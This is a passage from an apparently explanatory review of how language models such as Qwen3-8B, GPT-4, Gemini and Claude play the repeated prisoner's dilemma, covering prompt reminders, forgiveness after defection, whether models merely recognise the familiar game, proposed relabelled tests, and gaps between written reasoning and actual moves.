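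In its written reasoning, Qwen3-8B often worked out the expected payoff of a single round and then defected. Jung and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the whole game. With the reminder, the difference between Qwen's cooperation with generous and extortionate partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80, and its cooperation fell by about 0.9 after a defection. (The paper's summary table shows a rise from 0.29 to 0.80, but 0.29 is the average of all three reasoning models.) The reminder had little effect on the model without written reasoning.

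*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested the response to a single defection more directly by pairing GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 responded by defecting for the rest of the game, which is strong evidence against TFT but fits both grim and WSLS. GPT-4 became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Like the reminder in the Qwen experiment, this information changed the model's apparent rule without further training.

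### Models that have read about the game

Agents trained from scratch in the prisoner's dilemma learn about it only by playing, but language models have almost certainly been trained on descriptions of the game, of Axelrod's tournaments and of TFT. A language model might therefore return cooperation because it has inferred that doing so raises its score, or because it recognises the game and continues in a familiar way. It might also be able to explain TFT perfectly and still play something else.

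Two studies renamed the players' options but left the game recognizable. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with random pairs of letters and changed the order in which they appeared, following Akata and colleagues. But his standard prisoner's dilemma used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which appear in many descriptions of the game. Han and colleagues also used neutral option names, but they kept the story of the interrogated prisoners.

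A stronger test would keep the incentives but change everything a model might recognise. For example, two warehouses could decide each day whether to lend each other a driver, with payoffs of 47, 31, 12 and 4 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a model reciprocated much less in this version, much of its behaviour in the standard game would be due to recognising the game.

The experimenter could also do the opposite, keeping the prisoners' story but making each player's penalty depend only on its own choice. The partner's choice would then neither help nor harm the model, so the model would have nothing to reciprocate. If it still copied its partner, it would be following the familiar pattern of play rather than responding to help and harm.

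The models' own explanations can suggest why they made a move, but they can't replace such tests. Affonso found that the Gemini 3 models often wrote about "trust" and "reputation" until round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10, which fits their behaviour well. But a single explanation can be misleading. Affonso's example for Claude Opus 4.6 shows it cooperating straight after a defection, which it did only 4.5 per cent of the time.

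In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored written reasoning separately from behaviour. They tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, with TFT and AllD among the baselines, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the reasoning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 97 for reasoning, 92 for behaviour and 72 for communication. These differences show why it helps to measure the three separately. But the behaviour score combines several statistics, so we cannot tell from it how often the model cooperated after a defection. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the models tested, so its grades for its own reasoning are less reliable.

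Results for one model may not apply to the next version either. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over several generations. In the study by Han and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 61 per cent of its moves, but it had a different prompt and played with a copy of itself. To find out whether the model or the test explains the difference, a researcher would need to run both Nano models with the same prompts and scripted partners.
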